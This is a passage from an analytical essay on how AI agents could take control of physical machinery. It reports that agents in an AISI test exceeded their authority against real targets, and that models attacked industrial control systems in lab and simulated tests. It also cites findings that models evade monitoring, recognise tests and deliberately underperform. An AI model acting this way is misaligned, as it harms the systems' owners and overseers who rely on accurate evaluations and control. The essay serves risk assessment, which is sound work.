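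The last restriction seems the strongest, because an attacker cannot use an arm the robot doesn't have. A weakness of the receivers is that anyone who could forge the shutdown signal could stop a whole fleet. Vermeer and colleagues also concede that most of these restrictions have an economic cost, since such robots are valuable for their general abilities.

### Unauthorised acts by software agents in 2026

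The takeover route would require an agent to act against systems it was not authorised to touch. During 2026, several AI laboratories disclosed that their agents had done this to real outside systems.

*Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a case from AISI's own testing. AISI gave agents based on several models a cybersecurity challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

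The 8% rate applies to one challenge under deliberately permissive conditions, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate for ordinary products. This also wasn't loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, since staff regained control quickly. It would be a deviation on Apollo's scale. It does show that an agent can exceed its authority while pursuing a task people gave it, even without a plan to escape.

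AISI described the targets as people and organisations. No published case from 2026 appears to involve an agent that reached industrial equipment without anyone directing it there.

### Intrusion into industrial networks

Official tests, however, have included AI attacks on simulated industrial equipment. AISI's "Cooling Tower" exercise is a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it, but cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at such attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later failed too. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, both models had trouble with the ordinary computer network rather than the control system itself.

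Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview had completed the exercise in three of ten attempts by May 2026. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. According to The Decoder, AISI's simulations had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result shows what a model may do in a poorly protected network.

The consultancy Booz Allen went further by testing AI models on real equipment, in an isolated laboratory that resembled a factory and had hundreds of devices. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight of Booz Allen's goals, and that in the last test one took control of a robot arm and moved it. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Townsend's *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment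 in Minutes* (2026) gives the same figure.

This was an unofficial test by Booz Allen, which sells security services. Its staff chose the goals, and the models needed human approval before any physical action. Defences slowed the models, and on one run a setting on the equipment blocked a command to start a motor. That small failure supports the case for protection that a network command cannot change.

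Planning an attack is easier than completing one. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security firm Frenos tested ten models. *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* (Yeni Şafak) says the best three produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts, but *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* (Yeniçağ) puts their rate of full success at 18% to 32%. Some plans omitted critical steps or assumed access the attacker would not have had. Frenos said its results did not show that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

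In the best real-world case, people were also directing the AI. Attackers used commercial AI models, mainly Claude, against several Mexican government organisations, and the AI identified a water-sector system as a possible way to reach industrial controls. The security company Dragos found no evidence that the attackers reached those controls.

Human attackers already disrupt infrastructure. Help Net Security reports that, in the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI. The near-term concern is therefore people using AI to attack more sites with less skill. This requires neither an AI with its own aims nor most of the five conditions.

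The tests make the takeover argument more plausible than it was a year ago. They show two steps towards a takeover, but only separately. Agents have exceeded their authority on the live internet, and models have reached machinery in a laboratory when people told them to. No public evidence shows an agent doing both, and neither result shows an agent keeping control of equipment after people try to remove the agent.

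### Lessons that carry over

The risk of many machines sharing the same fault also applies to loss of control, where the fault would be harder to correct. A robotaxi company can recall its own fleet, but nobody can do the same for every machine connected to a popular model.

Permissions also tend to widen once a system works well. Google and ENEOS both used AI for advice at first and later gave it direct control. Both kept limits and an override, so neither was reckless, but they followed the human-led route that Apollo's researchers describe. The researchers' remedy is *least privilege*, giving a system only the permissions its task requires. An owner could apply it by making every new permission expire unless somebody renews it.

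Failed repairs could be harder to detect in general-purpose models than in cars. When Waymo's freeway repair proved inadequate, its cars visibly drove into closed lanes. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising a model for evading oversight can instead teach it to evade the monitoring, so the repair would appear to work because it had hidden the fault.

The problem of overloaded supervision also applies to loss of control. Waymo's remote staff could not keep up when thousands of requests arrived together. AI developers face a similar problem of scale and increasingly use AI to oversee other AI. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, warn that people may then struggle to understand or verify the oversight itself. If the overseer shares a blind spot with the system it watches, both can miss the same problem,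 which is another case of common-cause failure.

### Lessons that do not

Crash rates for self-driving cars don't measure the risk of losing control of an AI system. Waymo's 271 million miles are strong evidence about driving on city streets, but they provide no evidence about an agent that seeks new permissions. Even a long safe record for general-purpose models would mainly cover past models and the permissions they had.

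The statistical methods used to test present systems apply only partly to loss of control. The rule of three assumes that a system behaves the same way in trials and in use. This is reasonable for a robotaxi, which cannot tell a staged school bus from a real one, or at least has no reason to treat them differently. But Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, and that some have deliberately scored lower when told that a high score would restrict them. Running more trials would not correct the error this introduces.

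Fixed limits also need a different test when the system is a capable agent. A trip on a chemical vessel already has to withstand heat, wear and faulty commands, but it would also have to withstand the agent's attempts to get around it. A mechanical relief valve passes this test easily, but a software limit on the same network as the agent may not, even if it has never failed in ordinary service.

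### Signs that the gap is closing

The Institute for Security and Technology proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in behaviour. It defines warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (corrective measures no longer work). Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled evaluations, and level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. The scale is useful, but AISI's incident is hard to place on it because the agents acted against real targets during an evaluation.

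None of the seven indicators concerns machinery. For loss of control through machines, an assessor could also watch for these signs:

- **Planning.** A model runs varied physical work for days at a real site, recovering from its own mistakes without staff corrections. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* offers an early measure on the software side. Its estimate of the time for cyber task length to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 in February 2026, and two later models exceeded both trends.
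- **Range of machines.** Suppliers connect one model, with authority to send commands, to vehicles, robots and plant equipment that belong to many owners.
- **Permissions.** An agent reaches working industrial equipment that nobody told it to attack, or owners remove approval steps without adding limits outside the AI.
- **Stopping.** Containing an incident takes days instead of an hour, or a copy of the agent keeps running elsewhere after its operator shuts it down.
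- **Power, repair and parts.** Robots keep a site running for months, including repairs to each other, with no visits from technicians and no deliveries that people arrange.
- **Protection.** Owners replace separate trips and mechanical stops with software that the AI can reach over the network.

Outsiders could learn from product announcements that the range of machines had changed. Most of the other signs would become public only if a laboratory, plant owner or government chose to report them. AISI published its account a week after it detected the incident, but CISA's arrangements for reporting AI incidents at industrial sites are voluntary.
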